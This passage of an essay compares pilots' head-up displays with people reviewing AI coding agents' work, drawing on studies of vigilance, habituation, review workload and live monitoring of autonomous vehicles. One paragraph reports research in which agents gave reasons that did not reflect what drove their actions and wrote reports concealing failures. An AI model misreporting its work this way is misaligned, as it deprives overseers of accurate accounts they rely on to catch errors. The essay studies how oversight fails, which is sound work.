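Drivers can use ambient vision to stay in their lane while they read a HUD, but reading code and reading a summary both require focal vision.

The theory that people see HUD symbols as a separate object also fits code review poorly. It relies partly on the symbols staying still while the world moves behind them, whereas notes inside a code change scroll with the code and look much like it. The greater risk may be that a note affects how reviewers understand the code. For example, a reviewer who has just read "tidy up the login code" already has a harmless explanation for deleted lines.

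*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) provides some evidence from a task that used only text. Novices inspected software requirements, which state what a program must do, for signs of poor quality. They detected these signs less accurately with ChatGPT's help, and the help made no significant difference to how long they took. Those who began with ChatGPT also improved less with practice. ChatGPT's text may have influenced how the novices read the requirements, or they may simply have left more of the searching to it.

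The source of the text matters too. An altimeter's errors are unrelated to whether there is a jet on the runway, but a coding agent can write both the code and the summary of it, and one misunderstanding can put the same mistake in both. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

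HUD symbols can also be wrong. In the 1980 study, the runway wasn't where the instruments had led pilots to expect it, and seven of the eight pilots noticed because they could see the real runway. Our reviewer, however, has to work out what the code does before they can tell that the summary is wrong.

Some people make this problem worse by asking the agent to check its own work, and no change to the display's layout would make that check independent. One of Dissanayake's participants said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases".

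### Errors without a place or a moment

A jet taxiing onto the runway has a position and comes into view at a particular moment. The deleted account lock has only a position, in the code. A missing feature has neither, and some errors aren't visible until someone does something to reveal them. Another of Dissanayake's participants noticed that the supplied example never tested whether a program treated capital and small letters alike. The participant wrote a test for this, and the program failed it. Until then, a display would have had no visible failure to highlight.

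A gradual decline in an AI's quality is also hard to locate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice one. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture came from different recordings, a further sign of a fault.

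Only six participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. They overruled the AI often enough to beat it in the last three blocks, but did worse than people judging the recordings unaided.

Half of the participants had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. They gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their first judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the problem wasn't that they had tired or become worse at hearing heart murmurs.

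This result weakens the case for having our reviewer record a verdict before seeing an AI's marks. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Judging first had helped in Kunar's mammogram experiment, possibly because most of Kunar's marks were in the right place, whereas the heart AI was wrong on half of its 40 recordings. The last block also combined two faults, so it's unclear which caused the low scores.

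Recording reviewers' first verdicts and comparing them with the agents' could still help a team detect a decline in its agents that no individual reviewer had noticed. The doctors' first judgements stayed accurate while the AI got worse, so software that compared the two would have detected increasing disagreement.

### When pausing helps

A pilot on final approach has seconds to respond, while a code reviewer can usually stop, reread the code and run it. A display that saves half a second therefore matters far less in code review than during a landing.

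More time doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses, though. The doctors could replay each recording as often as they liked. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, people who spent longer on an inspection were less accurate, perhaps because those who found it difficult took longer.

The reviewer also can't pause on everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit with three quantities: the number of outputs that need review (V), the time a proper review of one takes (L), and the reviewer time available (C). Proper review of everything is possible only if:

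`V × L ≤ C`

Reviewing 200 changes at 12 minutes each already fills our reviewer's 40-hour week. If the agents delivered 300, the reviewer would have to leave a third of them unread or cut each review to eight minutes.

The number of errors that get through is:

`V × p × (1 – d)`

If a reviewer checks 200 changes a week, 2% of them are flawed, and the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each flaw, an average of 1.2 flaws a week get through. If the number of changes rises to 300 and the chance of catching each flaw falls to 50%, three get through. A reviewer with a growing queue is therefore under time pressure, much as a pilot is, but the pressure comes from the number of changes rather than from any single change.

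### Reviewers without a common training

Wickens and Yeh wanted to train pilots to deal with the HUD's drawbacks. That is realistic in aviation, where pilots train rigorously on their displays and most have a yearly medical exam that includes an eye test. Korentsides and colleagues point out that drivers get little more training than the dealer's explanation and the owner's manual. Drivers also vary more than pilots in age, eyesight and experience.

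Reviewers may differ even more in their skill at fixing defects. Advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects in Dissanayake's study than beginners did. But people who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing them than people who rarely did, so using agents doesn't seem to give people much practice in checking their work. One participant accepted a solution after running the tests, explaining, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation".

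Expertise may not be enough. Schlicker and colleagues found that doctors' experience made no difference to their results, but nearly half of the sample had no professional experience, which limits the comparison. A software team that wanted to follow aviation's example would have to develop its own training and test it with planted errors.

### Long, uneventful monitoring

Most HUD experiments kept pilots busy, so they reveal little about people who watch a system that rarely fails. Research on vigilance, the ability to watch for rare but critical events, is more relevant. It began in 1943, when Britain's air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues,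 2025) describes how detection fell steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. Overload theories hold that watching for faint signals uses up mental resources, while underload theories hold that the task is so monotonous that people's minds wander. Overseers would need less to do if overload is the cause, but more if underload is. One experiment found no decline at an intermediate level of demand, which would fit both theories, but later studies haven't always replicated this result.

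Researchers also disagree about what declines. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace this dispute to two papers from 1963. One found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, and the other that they became worse at telling signals from non-signals. For our flaw detector, the first would be a shift in threshold and the second a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop watching for part of the time. They would then report fewer real signals and fewer false ones, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two effects.

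The remedies are less controversial. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. People who supervise AI are therefore more likely to benefit from breaks and feedback than from a banner asking them to review carefully.

It's less clear how much of this applies to code review. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement arises largely because laboratory experiments force people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military monitoring. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity didn't fall over time, and research showing that people do better when they control the pace. Our reviewer controls the pace, and each change is different and requires a decision.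 Watching a dashboard of three agents that rarely go wrong is much more like watching Mackworth's clock.

Evidence from AI overseers is mixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, as vigilance research predicts. The doctors' unaided judgement didn't decline, so their results show a different effect.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a change over months in 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten code changes. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during this period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

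Reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that people checked less after repeated good experiences. But they didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so better code could also explain the change. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that people read more carefully. Planting errors in the code could help distinguish habituation from justified trust.

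Better agents could make the reviewer's job harder to justify. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that it costs more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer. Our reviewer reads for 40 hours to find at most four flaws, which is at least ten hours per flaw. If the agents improved to one flaw a week, finding it would take 40 hours of reading, four times the ten hours of repair assumed earlier. Unless a missed flaw could do far more damage than ten hours of repair, the reviewer's time would be better spent on the kinds of change that agents still get wrong, if the team knows which those are.

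### AI supervision that resembles a cockpit

Someone could reply that code review is the wrong comparison. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing work after it is done, monitoring it in real time and steering it. Code review is a form of auditing. Someone who supervises driverless vehicles from a control room, or watches live for an agent about to delete a database, is in a position much closer to a pilot's, because they often can't pause events and a few seconds can matter.

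Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of job in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated driverless car or drone. About ten seconds into each run, up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres a second from about 50 metres away. The drone hovered in place, so they could reach it in little more than three seconds. Participants had camera views on three large screens, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both.

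Participants rated their awareness of the situation higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload was no higher. This fits the driving research in which people responded faster to vibrations than to HUD warnings. Multiple-resource theory also predicts this result when information moves from a busy sense to a free one. Participants found the drone harder to monitor than the car, probably because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight positions on the ground.

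People rated themselves as more aware with only the vest than with only the screens, perhaps because the vest pointed out only the hazards. These ratings call for caution because Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which this kind of rating was more closely related to confidence than a test of what people knew. The study therefore doesn't show whether someone wearing the vest would notice a hazard that it failed to signal. It also doesn't show what happens after hours without a hazard, since the hazards arrived within seconds.

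Even remote driving differs from a cockpit. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) notes that remote operators can't feel the vehicle's movement or hear its surroundings, and that their connection adds a delay. It is also unclear how many vehicles one person can supervise. When one vehicle needs the operator's full attention, somebody else may have to watch the others. Our reviewer would have the same problem if one of three agents they were watching live needed help.

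An overseer who has to step in suddenly may not know what has been happening. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes this as the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise systems that rarely fail can struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response. One of Dissanayake's interviewees scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. An alarm would get that person's attention, but they would also need to see what the agent had been doing and which of its actions they could still undo.

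### Sorting the findings

The table applies to someone who reviews finished work, as our reviewer does. Some entries would differ for live monitoring. The evidence from AI overseers is also limited, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that most experiments on human oversight have used artificial checking tasks.

| Finding from pilots or drivers | Does it carry over? | Reason |
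|---|---|---|
| People can look at an unexpected event without noticing it | Yes | It also happens in ordinary films, with no see-through display |
| People miss more first surprises than later ones | Yes | People checking an agent's code missed fewer defects after seeing their first results |
| Good average performance and favourable opinions can hide misses | Yes | People checking AI answers became more confident in wrong ones without catching more of them |
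| Attaching information to what it describes helps people use it | Needs testing | Links to evidence seemed to speed up checking, but hardly changed accuracy |
| A compelling guidance display can draw attention away from other things | Needs testing | A summary could have the same effect, but people also miss flaws because they don't understand the code |
| Irrelevant information slows people's responses | Needs testing | Padding made a chatbot task more work, but its effect on missed flaws is unknown |
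| People respond faster to vibrations than to HUD warnings | Needs testing, for live monitoring only | A flaw in finished code can wait a few seconds |
| A HUD saves time by reducing eye movements and refocusing | No | The reviewer's panes are close together on one monitor |
| Symbols can hide the scene behind them | No | Notes in a code change push lines apart instead of covering them |
| People see still symbols and a moving scene as separate objects | No | Notes and code are both text and scroll together |
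| Looking away for more than 2 seconds is dangerous | No | Finished code doesn't change while the reviewer looks away, and live monitoring would need its own limit |
| Pilots miss a particular percentage of unexpected events | No | The rate depends on the event, and flaws in code range from easy to nearly impossible to spot |
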